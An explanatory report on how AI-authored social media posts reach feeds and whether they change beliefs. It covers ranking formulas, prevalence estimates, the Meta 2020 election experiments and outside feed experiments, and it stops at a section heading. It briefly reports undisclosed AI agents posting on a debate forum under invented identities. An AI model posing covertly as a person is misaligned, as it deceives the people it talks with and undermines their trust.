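# How AI-authored posts in social feeds affect belief and behaviour, and how to measure it

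## What AI publishes in feeds, and what counts as an effect

Social media platforms show each user a feed, a stream of posts that a ranking algorithm usually chooses and orders. AI models have produced a growing share of what appears in feeds since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In this report, an AI-authored post is any post, reply or image that an AI model produced and a feed displayed, whoever owns the account. Researchers, regulators and the platforms want to know whether such posts change what people believe and do.

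Public debate about the effects of AI-authored posts often treats four questions as one: how many people saw the content, whether they reacted to it, whether their beliefs changed, and whether the change lasted. The answer to one question may not predict the answers to the others. A network of fake accounts can post a million times and reach almost nobody, and a single post can draw thousands of furious replies without persuading anyone who wrote them.

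### How a post reaches a user

Publishing a post only makes it available. The selection process that follows is best documented for X, which has released parts of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version backwards from the finished timeline. When a user opens the "For You" page, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model predicts how the user would react to each post, and the system ranks the posts by score. Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are more than 48 hours old, already seen by the user, or marked as unsafe. The remaining posts go into the timeline along with advertisements and account suggestions. A user who scrolls past thirty of these posts has seen under 2% of the pool, and each of those thirty displays is one impression.

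Facebook's feed works in much the same way. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes collecting posts from a user's friends, Pages and groups, cutting them to about 500 with a lightweight model, predicting the user's reactions, and sorting the posts by a relevance score.

The score itself is simple arithmetic. X, in its May 2026 description of the system, lists fifteen actions that the model predicts, from liking, replying and reposting to muting the author or reporting the post. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

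Score = Σ (weight × probability of action)

Muting, blocking and reporting carry negative weights. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) give some of the 2023 weights: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. They also note that X lowered the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026.

Two invented posts show how the weights affect ranking. The first has a 20% chance of a like, 4% of a repost and 1% of a reply, so under the 2023 weights it scores 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.135 = 0.275. The second is duller but more likely to provoke argument, with chances of 5%, 1% and 2%, so it scores 0.305 and ranks higher. If the reply weight drops from 13.5 to 5.0 and the other two weights stay the same, the first post scores 0.19 and the second 0.135, so the first now ranks higher even though neither post has changed.

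The sum doesn't take into account whether a post is true or whether it changes anyone's mind. Platforms do adjust the result for other reasons. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer read, a reply from a stranger loses a quarter of its score for being a reply and a quarter of the remainder for coming from a stranger, which leaves 56% of the original. (These are the defaults in the code; X can override them in production.) X's own language model, Grok, can also attach labels such as "slop" and "low quality" to posts, but the release contains no definition of either, and the auditors could not tell from the code which labels were switched on. So someone has to measure how many people see an AI-authored post, because an outsider cannot work it out from the text.

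### Three routes into the feed

Some AI-authored posts come from platform-owned AI accounts, which are openly automated. Grok on X is a current example. Users tag it in a public thread and it replies there. Weibo, the Chinese platform, runs a comparable account called CommentRobot.

Others come from covert personas, accounts that pass as people but post text written by software. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the comments that undisclosed AI agents left on a live debate forum during a field experiment, since discontinued. Moderators and users had objected to the hidden automation and the agents' invented identities.

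In the third and most ordinary route, people generate text or images with a model and post them under their own names. Candidates for office now do this. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) found rising use that campaigns did not disclose. The study ran detection tools on US candidates' text and images, searched them for any acknowledgement of AI, and checked campaign-finance reports for AI spending.

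A few cases don't fit neatly into any of these categories. X lets outside developers' software write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear beneath misleading posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) evaluated one such program, which wrote notes on nearly 1,600 posts over three months. The program was openly automated, but X did not own it.

How hard AI posts are to count depends largely on how they reach the feed. Anyone with access to X's data can list every reply Grok has made, because the account name identifies the author. Investigators have to identify covert personas before they can count their posts. When people post AI text under their own names, investigators usually have only the text to go on, so their counts depend on detection software and include its errors.

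### How common AI-authored posts are

The most widely circulated figure is that AI writes 41% of LinkedIn posts. It comes from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, and applies only to posts of more than 250 words. For posts of 50 to 250 words, the share was 30%, according to the breakdown The Decoder published. Pangram does not scan anything shorter. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026), the source of the 41% figure, drew on about a million posts that users of Pangram's browser extension had scanned since late April and agreed to share.

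*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports a later and larger count from a second vendor, GPTZero, whose extension has scanned 43 million distinct posts since February. Between July and October, the extension flagged 18% of the posts it scanned on five large platforms as AI.

| Platform | Cui: all scanned posts, July–October 2026 | Spero: 50–250 words, April–June 2026 | Spero: over 250 words, April–June 2026 |
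|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | 30% | 41% |
| Facebook | 25% | – | – |
| X | 13% | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | about 5% | 3% | 13% |
| YouTube | about 5% | – | – |
| Medium | – | 28% | 31% |
| Substack | – | 12% | 10% |

The two LinkedIn figures, 41% and 42%, are only weak confirmation of each other, because one covers only long posts and the other covers every post scanned. Either LinkedIn's AI share grew between spring and autumn, or the detectors or their users differ. Both samples also contain only posts seen by people who chose to install an AI detector, whose feeds may well be unusual. Both companies sell AI detectors, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

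Academic studies of social posts are more careful than the vendor figures but considerably older. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. They kept only texts of at least 250 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and counted a text as machine-written only when their detector gave a probability of at least 99%. By that test, AI text was marginal overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities in some months. The researchers call the estimate very conservative, so it is closer to a lower bound than to a best guess. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, collected 2.4 million posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit. Neither study covers LinkedIn, Facebook or X, and the 2026 figures for those platforms come from vendors.

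The best recent research estimate is for web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated text in August 2026, after correcting for the detector's known error rates. Pew Research Center (2026) ran a detector over samples from the same kind of web crawl and found signs of AI authorship on about one in ten .com pages, but on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Much of the web is old, while most posts in a feed are a few hours or days old, so the share among newer pages is probably the closest comparison for feeds. It makes the vendors' overall 14% to 18% look plausible, but it doesn't test the figure for any one platform.

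Averages also hide differences within a platform. On Reddit, Spero found that people had written 98% of the replies, while 11.6% of top-level posts contained AI writing. Reddit's overall figure is low mostly because replies made up 72% of what the extension scanned there.

### A share of posts is not a share of impressions

All of these numbers count each post once, regardless of how many people saw it. If AI wrote 40 of the 100 posts on a small platform, and those 40 got 100 impressions each while the other 60 got 1,000 each, AI would account for 40% of posts but about 6% of impressions (4,000 of 64,000).

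In practice, the gap between AI's share of uploads and its share of the audience can be wider. The music service Deezer reported in *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) that AI-made tracks were 44% of daily uploads but between 1% and 3% of streams. Deezer judged 85% of those streams fraudulent, so the real audience was smaller still. It credits its own countermeasures for the low share of streams. Music streaming differs from a social feed, but LinkedIn has announced similar measures, with an executive saying this year that the company would detect AI-generated posts and rank them lower.

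Counts of generated material are even further from what people see. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI services will produce between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026, but many of these never leave the user's account.

AI-authored posts can also make up a larger share of impressions than of posts if a ranking algorithm favours them. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments on Reddit scored about as well with voters as human ones, and occasionally better. Platforms could measure the share of impressions from their own logs, and engineers already calculate similar figures for other purposes. *OneShot* (2026), a paper on a video-recommendation system, reports a "source rate", the percentage of displayed items that came from one particular retrieval model. The same calculation for AI-authored posts would measure exposure to them.

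### What might change

An "effect" of AI-authored posts could be a change in any of several outcomes. For example, a city might plan to charge cars for entering the centre, and AI-authored posts might attack the plan.

- Exposure is the number or share of a user's impressions that come from a given kind of source: here, how many of the posts on a resident's screen this month were AI-authored attacks on the charge.
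- Engagement covers the reactions that the platform records, such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and time spent.
- A factual belief is something a person holds to be true and that evidence can check, for instance that the charge applies to bicycles.
- An attitude is an evaluation: how strongly the resident supports or opposes the charge, typically on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Perceived majority opinion is the resident's guess at what other people think. Fifty fake accounts might leave her own view alone and still convince her that the whole city hates the plan.
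- Off-platform behaviour is what she does elsewhere, such as voting in the referendum, signing a petition or selling the car.

Software logs exposure and engagement automatically, but researchers have to survey people to measure their beliefs, their attitudes and what they think the majority believes. To learn whether a change lasted, researchers have to survey the same people again weeks later, when some will no longer answer.

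Engagement can rise without any change in belief. Suppose researchers show 10,000 residents posts falsely claiming that cyclists will have to pay a charge, and withhold the posts from another 10,000. The first group writes 30% more replies that week, but a survey then finds that 12% of each group believes the claim. The extra replies came from cyclists correcting the error and from people who were already angry about the charge. Under a formula like X's, those replies would also raise the posts' ranking and bring them more impressions, so a dashboard of reach and reactions would make the campaign look successful.

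### Reading the numbers

The example depends on random assignment, which means that chance alone decided who saw the posts. Without it, comparing residents who saw the posts with those who didn't could mislead, because the ranking algorithm picks posts to suit each user. People who saw attacks on the charge would probably have been more hostile to it already. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except exposure to the posts, including traits nobody thought to measure.

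Some people in the first group will never open the app that week. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, including these people. If 60% of the group saw the posts and their support for the charge fell by 5 points, while support among the other 40% did not change, the intention-to-treat effect is a fall of 3 points, which understates the effect on those who saw the posts. Dropping the people who never opened the app would bring back the original problem, since people who open the app every day differ from people who do not.

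Studies can measure opinion on different scales, so researchers compare effects by dividing them by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If support for the charge has an SD of 30 points, a 3-point fall is 0.1 SD. This is a small shift, which would move the average resident from the 50th percentile to about the 46th if opinions follow a bell curve.

Any such estimate depends partly on chance, because a different random draw of residents would have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true effect in about 95 of every 100 studies. When the range includes zero, researchers usually report "no significant effect" or "no detectable effect".

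A null result can be compatible with a real effect, though people often read it as "no effect". Suppose one study of 400 people and another of 17,000 both estimate an effect of 0.02 SD. The confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.22 for the small study and from about −0.01 to 0.05 for the large one. Both results are null, but the large study rules out an effect as big as 0.1 SD, while the small one is compatible with a shift of about 0.2 SD in either direction. So when a paper such as *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports a null result on the test its researchers committed to in advance, the width of the interval is more informative than the label "null".

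Platforms have such large samples that they can detect very small changes in engagement. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes two successive changes to how TikTok finds candidate videos. The first change's effect on general engagement was "not significant". The second raised general engagement by 0.0111%, roughly one extra unit in nine thousand, and counted as a success. The first change may also have had a true effect of about that size, which the test missed.

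Surveys measure beliefs far less precisely than server logs measure engagement, because surveys reach thousands of people and logs cover every user. A study that measures both can therefore easily find that AI-authored posts raised engagement but had no detectable effect on beliefs, even if the effect on beliefs was larger in standard deviations.

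## Experiments run inside Facebook and Instagram

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study is the largest project to combine platform logs with survey answers from the same people. Outside academics and researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, ran randomised experiments on consenting users around that year's presidential election. The experiments took place two years before ChatGPT and involved no AI-authored posts, but they are still the best evidence on how much people's beliefs change when the contents of their feeds change a lot.

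### Recruitment, consent and records

In August and September 2020, Meta placed survey invitations at the top of users' feeds. About 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation and 193,880 (1.3%) consented, according to Iyer's summary, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023, updated 2025). The researchers asked these volunteers to answer five surveys, share records of their platform activity, and let software track their internet use elsewhere.

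*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in most detail. Participants took two surveys before Meta changed anyone's feed on 24 September and three more while the changes were in effect. The last survey closed on 23 December, the day the experiment ended. The researchers could compare a person's answers about election fraud with a daily record of the posts that person had viewed, clicked, liked or reshared. Participants did not know which version of the feed they had. They could leave at any time, and they could withdraw their data until February 2023, when the team cut the link between survey answers and identities. The team had also committed to ending the intervention before the election if it changed certain measures of welfare much more than expected.

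People who accept such an invitation differ from typical users. In this sample, 57% were women, half had a college degree, and they used Facebook more than the typical user. The researchers weighted the survey answers to resemble all eligible adult users, but weighting can only correct for measured traits, and willingness to let a company study you is hard to measure. Drop-out was a smaller problem, since 82.6% of the 28,296 eligible participants completed at least one survey after the election.

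| Experiment | Participants | Length | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram users | three months | newest posts first, no ranking by predicted reaction |
| No reshares | Facebook users | three months | no reshared posts in the feed |
| Like-minded sources | 23,377 Facebook users | three months | lower ranking for friends, groups and Pages that shared the user's politics |
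| Untrustworthy sources | nearly 16,000 Facebook and Instagram users | three months | far fewer posts from repeat publishers of misinformation |
| Political ads | 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users | six weeks | no political ads |
| Deactivation | 19,857 Facebook and 15,585 Instagram users | six weeks | no access to the account |

### Changing the order and the sources

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random group of users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on both platforms and liked, commented and reshared less. They spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. Content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of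 the feed to 48.1%. After three months, these users did not differ significantly from the control group in affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other), positions on issues, knowledge of the news or self-reported voting.

This null result is hard to interpret because the experiment changed several things at once. If false stories and insults both inflame people, a feed with more false stories and fewer insults could have two real effects that cancel out.

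A narrower experiment removed reshared posts from the feed. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports a large drop in political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and fewer clicks and reactions overall. Friends' posts fell by 10 percentage points as a share of the feed, and posts from groups filled most of the gap. According to Iyer, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more, which is about 5% less time than the control group. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or on belief in various factual claims. People in the sample who saw no reshares knew less about recent news, evidently because reshares had carried a good deal of accurate news, though the researchers were unsure whether this effect would hold for all users.

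The like-minded experiment has the fullest published numbers. For each participant, Meta ranked every post from politically similar friends, groups and Pages lower, including posts about holidays and recipes. It used the strongest demotion that would not leave some feeds nearly empty. A typical person in the control group viewed 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. In the treatment group the figures were 255 and 92, so the like-minded share fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The replacements came more from politically neutral sources than from opponents: cross-cutting sources, meaning those on the other political side, rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. (For two days around the election a server fault let some of the demoted posts back in.)

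Total clicks and likes on like-minded content fell by 0.24 SD because participants saw less of it. But they were more likely to react to each like-minded post they saw, and the rate of comments and reshares rose by 0.13 SD. Time on Facebook barely changed (−0.02 SD, 95% interval −0.050 to 0.004). A ranking algorithm that learned only from the engagement rate would have predicted that these users wanted more of the like-minded content the researchers were reducing.

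Attitudes did not change measurably on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. Nyhan and colleagues also calculated equivalence bounds, which show how large an effect the data can exclude. The widest bounds, 0.001 to 0.111 SD, were for a measure of whether people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, where the estimate was 0.056 SD. Across all eight outcomes, the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction. None of 272 estimates for subgroups, such as strong partisans and people with low digital literacy, was significant after correction for the number of tests.

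These three experiments almost certainly share one control group, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The control groups have identical figures in all three papers, with 53.7% like-minded content and 20.7% cross-cutting content. If that shared group was by chance a little more or less polarized than it should have been, all three comparisons would carry the same error.

### Removing the ads, and removing the platform

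*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment that tested a smaller change on a larger sample. For six weeks before the election, Meta withheld political ads from random subsets of users. The researchers found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, campaign contributions, views of the candidates or turnout, either overall or among Democrats or Republicans. This may be partly because most presidential ads went to the parties' own supporters and the most common kind asked for money.

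Deactivation is the strongest form of removal, since it takes away the whole feed. Gentzkow, Allcott and their co-authors recruited people who used Facebook or Instagram for more than 15 minutes a day. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week, a difference of about five weeks. Some people in the six-week group logged in anyway. The researchers adjusted for this using instrumental variables, a method that in its simplest form divides the intention-to-treat effect by the share of people whose behaviour the offer changed. In the earlier example of the city charge, dividing the 3-point difference by 60% gives the 5-point effect on those who saw the posts.

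In the main estimates Iyer reports, leaving Facebook lowered people's knowledge of recent news by 0.098 SD. It raised their ability to tell true statements from circulating misinformation by 0.042 SD, although that result did not survive correction for the number of outcomes. In the same experiment, leaving improved Facebook users' emotional state by 0.060 SD. Surveys of this size can therefore detect small changes, which makes the null results on polarization more informative. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* repeated the experiment around France's 2022 presidential election and confirms the earlier findings on news knowledge and well-being.

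The estimated effect of quitting Facebook on affective polarization was −0.031 SD, with an interval from −0.062 to 0.000. This result is just significant on its own (p = 0.049), but the researchers tested many outcomes, and some will reach significance by chance. After they adjusted for this, the p-value was 0.189, which is not significant. The Instagram estimate was almost the same, at −0.030 SD. Quitting either platform for the weeks before an election therefore probably lowers affective polarization by between 0 and 0.06 SD. Removing only one part of a platform should usually have a smaller effect than quitting it, unless the parts have opposing effects.

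The results on voting are less reassuring because the intervals exclude only effects on turnout larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, and an effect that size can decide a close election.

### Removing untrustworthy sources

The experiment most relevant to the worry about AI-authored posts was published only in July 2026. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) measured how much content active US adults saw from repeat publishers of misinformation, then cut that content for a random half of a group of volunteers.

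A source counted as untrustworthy once Meta had given it two strikes, based on outside fact-checkers' ratings. Such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), a trade-press account of the paper, reports that 80% of the exposure went to 23% of users on Facebook (53 million accounts) and 11% on Instagram. For the top 2.5% of Facebook users, at least 14% of the feed came from such sources. Users saw most of this content through accounts they had chosen to follow, not mainly through algorithmic recommendations.

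The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and cut exposure through the feed by about 70% on both platforms. Total views fell by less, about 54%, from 5.6 to 2.6 a day on Facebook and from 22.9 to 10.6 on Instagram. Presumably people still saw these sources outside the feed, for instance by visiting a Page directly. According to Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney who was not one of the authors, the change removed about three of the 250 posts a person saw each day on Facebook, and 12 of roughly 1,050 on Instagram.

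For each platform, the researchers had registered ten outcomes in advance, among them polarization, trust in the media, acceptance of false claims and skill at separating true statements from false ones. They found no measurable effect on any outcome, even among participants who had seen the most untrustworthy content beforehand.

The abstract and the press accounts give no confidence intervals for these outcomes, so the smallest effect the study could have detected has to be estimated from its sample size. For two equal groups totalling N people, a difference measured in SD has a 95% margin of about 1.96 × 2/√N. That is about ±0.03 SD if all 16,000 people used one platform, and about ±0.04 SD on each platform if they were split evenly between two. Adjusting for answers from earlier surveys narrows these margins and survey weighting widens them, so the figures are only rough guides. An experiment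 of this size would probably have detected a shift of 0.1 SD across the whole sample.

The claim about the heaviest consumers is much less well supported. The margin would be about ±0.06 SD if the subgroup were the top quarter of the sample, and ±0.2 SD if it were the top 2.5%, perhaps 400 people. Rizoiu also notes, without giving figures, that the estimates for this group are less precise. This imprecision matters because exposure was so concentrated. A Facebook user who saw 250 posts a day, 14% of them from these sources, would have seen 35 such posts daily. If removal changes anyone's beliefs, it should change these users' beliefs, and the data can't rule out a moderate effect on them.

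The definition of "untrustworthy" also limits the result. Meta's fact-checking partners published only about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. Software then applied their verdicts to matching content, and Meta labelled about 180 million pieces of content that year. Anything the process missed counted as trustworthy and stayed in the feed. Researchers have quantified this gap only for COVID vaccine content, where an estimate cited by Rizoiu found that unflagged misleading material had 46 times the total impact of the material fact-checkers flagged. The experiment therefore measured the effect of removing only what Meta had identified as untrustworthy, which is less than all misinformation.

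Nobody can now repeat the experiment in the United States, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking there in 2025, along with the strike system that supplied the list of sources. According to the paper, its results offer limited guidance on what happens after such a change, because exposure could rise considerably.

### The emergency ranking measures

One sharp dispute about the project concerns its control groups. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its feed algorithm to slow the spread of claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in a *Science* letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that these changes had altered the ordinary feed that Guess and colleagues compared with their chronological one.

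Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta that records views of links to more than a thousand news sources. The untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than before. The three-month experiments ended on 23 December, so a little over half of their 91 days fell inside that period, as did both post-election surveys. The before-and-after comparison had no random assignment, and other things changed after the election too. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that their period doesn't exactly match the experiments' and that they defined untrustworthy content differently. They got similar results with a second set of ratings.

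Guess and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed held 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's share of this content by the full 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed unchanged, then without them the algorithmic feed would have held about 78% (0.591/0.76) of the chronological feed's share, a gap of 22%. On these assumptions, which are generous to the critics, the measures account for nearly half of the difference, and Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed.

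Guess and colleagues accepted in their reply that their control condition had changed, according to the summary in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al* (Beckwith, 2024). They said this might limit how far the results apply elsewhere but did not affect the study's validity, since the paper had always described a comparison with the algorithm "used by Facebook at the time of the study". *Science* published an editorial alongside the letters. Its editors wanted a more prominent caveat on the paper than a letter below it would provide, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

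Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups valid, whatever the algorithm was doing. It doesn't support the paper's broader suggestion, quoted in the letter, that algorithms may not be the root cause of polarization, because the study compared against an unusually cautious version of the algorithm for half the period. However, Bagchi and colleagues have no data on attitudes, which they would need to overturn the null results.

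The objection has only modest consequences for the untrustworthy-sources experiment. If the emergency measures had already removed 24% of such content, participants would otherwise have seen about 7.4 untrustworthy posts a day instead of 5.6. The same percentage cut would then have removed four posts a day instead of three, and one extra post seems unlikely to turn a null result into a large effect. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the deactivation study, because its participants got their accounts back on 4 November. It may still apply in part, because another paper from the project, on how posts spread, dates some emergency measures to the two weeks before the vote.

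The letter's wider complaint seems to me its strongest part. The academics had to register their hypotheses in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to the product they were studying. The public still does not know the exact timing and effect of most of the 63 measures. A company that knows it is being studied could make its feed look better during the research, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

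### Meta's part in the research

Meta supplied the participants, the classifiers, the logs and much of the money. AdNews reports that the company covered participant fees, recruitment and data collection, and Rizoiu counts 12 current or former Meta employees among the 2026 paper's 30 authors. To limit Meta's influence, the academics agreed beforehand that they would take no pay from the company, that they would register their analysis plans before they had data, and that the lead academic authors would have the final say over the analysis and the text. The Annenberg School for Communication's *New Studies Investigate Exposure to Misinformation and Deceptive Online Networks* (2026) describes an agreement between Meta and 17 academics that the academics would publish whatever they found. Other papers from the project measured things that could reflect badly on Meta, such as how many people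 covert networks reached.

These rules guard against suppression but do much less about the choice of questions. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe it, called the studies rigorous and ethical. But he also concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, an arrangement he called "independence by permission".

*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* makes a second criticism, that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate. In the like-minded experiment, for example, a Meta model classified people's political leanings, and other Meta software labelled posts as uncivil. Errors in those classifiers would make the treatment less precise and pull the estimated effects towards zero. They would not bias the attitude surveys directly, since participants reported their own views. The reply also says that none of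 the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

Switching off reshares for three months on Facebook's own servers required Meta's involvement. Researchers have since tested feeds on X without the platform's help, but with smaller samples and less control over what people see.

### From removing posts to adding them

Every experiment in the project removed something from the feed or rearranged it. In the like-minded study, the researchers chose this for ethical reasons, to avoid the risk of polarizing anyone. The worry about AI-authored posts, however, is about what people add to the feed.

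The most common objection is that three months without a kind of post cannot undo the effects of years of seeing it. Whether that is right depends on how fast beliefs fade when nothing reinforces them. Suppose years of steady exposure have moved a user's belief by 0.5 SD, and this shift decays with a fixed half-life once all the posts disappear.

| Half-life of the belief | Shift visible after 13 weeks of removal |
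|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.49 SD |
| One year | 0.08 SD |
| Five years | 0.02 SD |

A study with a margin of ±0.03 SD would easily detect the first, probably detect the second and miss the third. So the null results are strong evidence against large effects that need constant renewal, but weak evidence about slow, durable ones. Nyhan and colleagues concede that their design cannot capture the cumulative effects of earlier use. They found no sign that the effect differed by age or by years since joining Facebook. This eases the concern slightly, but even fairly recent members may have seen years of similar material on television or elsewhere.

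In this simple model, adding the same posts to a new user's feed for 13 weeks would produce a shift equal in size to that from removing them, but in the opposite direction. The sizes differ when the first few posts have most of the effect. If a person needs to see a rumour three times to believe it, cutting her exposure from six posts a day to three changes nothing, while raising it from none to three makes her believe it. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that showing people less like-minded content might similarly reduce polarization by less than showing them more would increase it.

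The topic also matters. These experiments asked Americans about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and election fraud during the most heavily covered weeks of a presidential campaign, when most people had made up their minds and heard about little else. In the earlier example of a city's plan to charge cars for entering the centre, many residents would have no opinion, and AI-authored posts might be the first thing they read about it.

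Some AI-authored posts also do things that no post in the 2020 experiments did, such as answering a particular user's objections within seconds, repeatedly, under a covert persona. An AI account can also reply to anyone, whereas most of the untrustworthy content in 2020 came from sources that people already followed. Removing sources requires a list of them, but an AI account created last week has no strikes, and nobody would want to remove a neighbour for posting a model's text under his own name. A test would therefore have to rely on detection software, and every AI-authored post that the software missed would stay in the treatment group's feed and shrink the measured effect.

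Experiments that add posts to feeds and those that remove them share another limit. Meta changed the feeds of scattered individuals while their friends' feeds stayed the same. Guess and colleagues point out that people on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds the algorithm had ranked. If AI-authored posts work by changing what a whole circle of friends talks about, clearing them from one member's feed would leave most of the effect in place, and the comparison between groups would not show it.

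Removal tests are a good way to measure what a platform would achieve in the short run by filtering out a kind of content. If X or LinkedIn withheld AI-authored posts from a random group of users for three months, the company would learn how such a filter affects its current users. The 2020 experiments provide a reasonable starting guess. Removing a few posts a day on a subject where people already hold firm views is likely to shift attitudes by less than 0.1 SD on average, and a study would need many thousands of people to detect that.

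## Feed experiments run without the platform's help

Outside researchers can't change volunteers' feeds on the platform's servers, as Meta could, so they pay people to change a setting or ask them to install software that edits the feed as the page loads. Since 2023, teams have used these methods on X, Facebook and Reddit. Some found that changing the feed changes political attitudes, which the Meta experiments had not found.

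### How outsiders change a feed

In 2023, every X user could choose between a "For you" tab, filled by an algorithm, and a "Following" tab, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Researchers can randomly assign people to one tab and pay them to stay on it. This method is cheap and covers phones as well as computers. But it can only compare feeds that the platform already offers, and researchers mostly have to rely on participants' reports that they stayed on the assigned tab.

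A browser extension, a small program that a user adds to a browser such as Chrome, allows much finer changes. EurekAlert! compares the kind that edits feeds to an ad blocker. When the user opens X, X's server sends the browser a batch of posts. Before the page displays them, the extension sends their text to the researchers' server, where a language model or another classifier scores each post. That server then sends back a new order, sometimes with posts deleted or inserted, and the user sees what looks like an ordinary feed.

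Sending posts through a separate server slows the page down. If only the treatment group had a slower feed, researchers could not separate the effect of the posts from the effect of waiting. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, therefore sent the control group's posts through the same server and held every response for the same half-second. They also introduced the delay gradually over each person's first two weeks, so that fewer people would uninstall.

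Extensions work in desktop browsers but not in phone apps, where most social media use happens. They also receive only the posts the platform sends, so researchers who want to add posts must find them elsewhere. The software breaks easily. For its first 16 days, one of Stray's algorithms worked on x.com but not on twitter.com.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid people to use one of X's two feeds. In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. After a first survey, which 6,043 people completed, YouGov's software randomly assigned each of them a feed. Participants earned $2.50 for using that feed for about seven weeks and then answering a second survey, which 4,965 completed. Some also ran an extension that recorded their feed setting, and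 89% of these were on the assigned feed. In the full sample, 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the study, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore let the researchers measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

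| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD (not significant) |
| All political views combined | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
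| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

In raw answers, 25.2% of those switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the difference, and Democrats' views hardly changed. Seven weeks on the algorithmic feed did not change people's party loyalties or their feelings about the two parties.

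The null result for switching off is fairly precise. The p-value for the combined index implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which excludes a liberal shift as large as the conservative shift from switching on.

The evidence for the switch-on result is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues asked about party loyalty in both surveys, but about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second. The comparison therefore relies on two groups of about 600 people having started with similar views on those three topics. Randomisation makes that likely, and the groups did match on the traits that the first survey measured. The combined index has a p-value of 0.004, so a chance result is unlikely but still possible.

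Drop-out is a smaller worry. About a fifth of participants left before the second survey, in nearly equal numbers from both feeds. People who had to change their setting were slightly more likely to leave, and the researchers calculated bounds to check that this could not explain the results.

### Why switching it off did nothing

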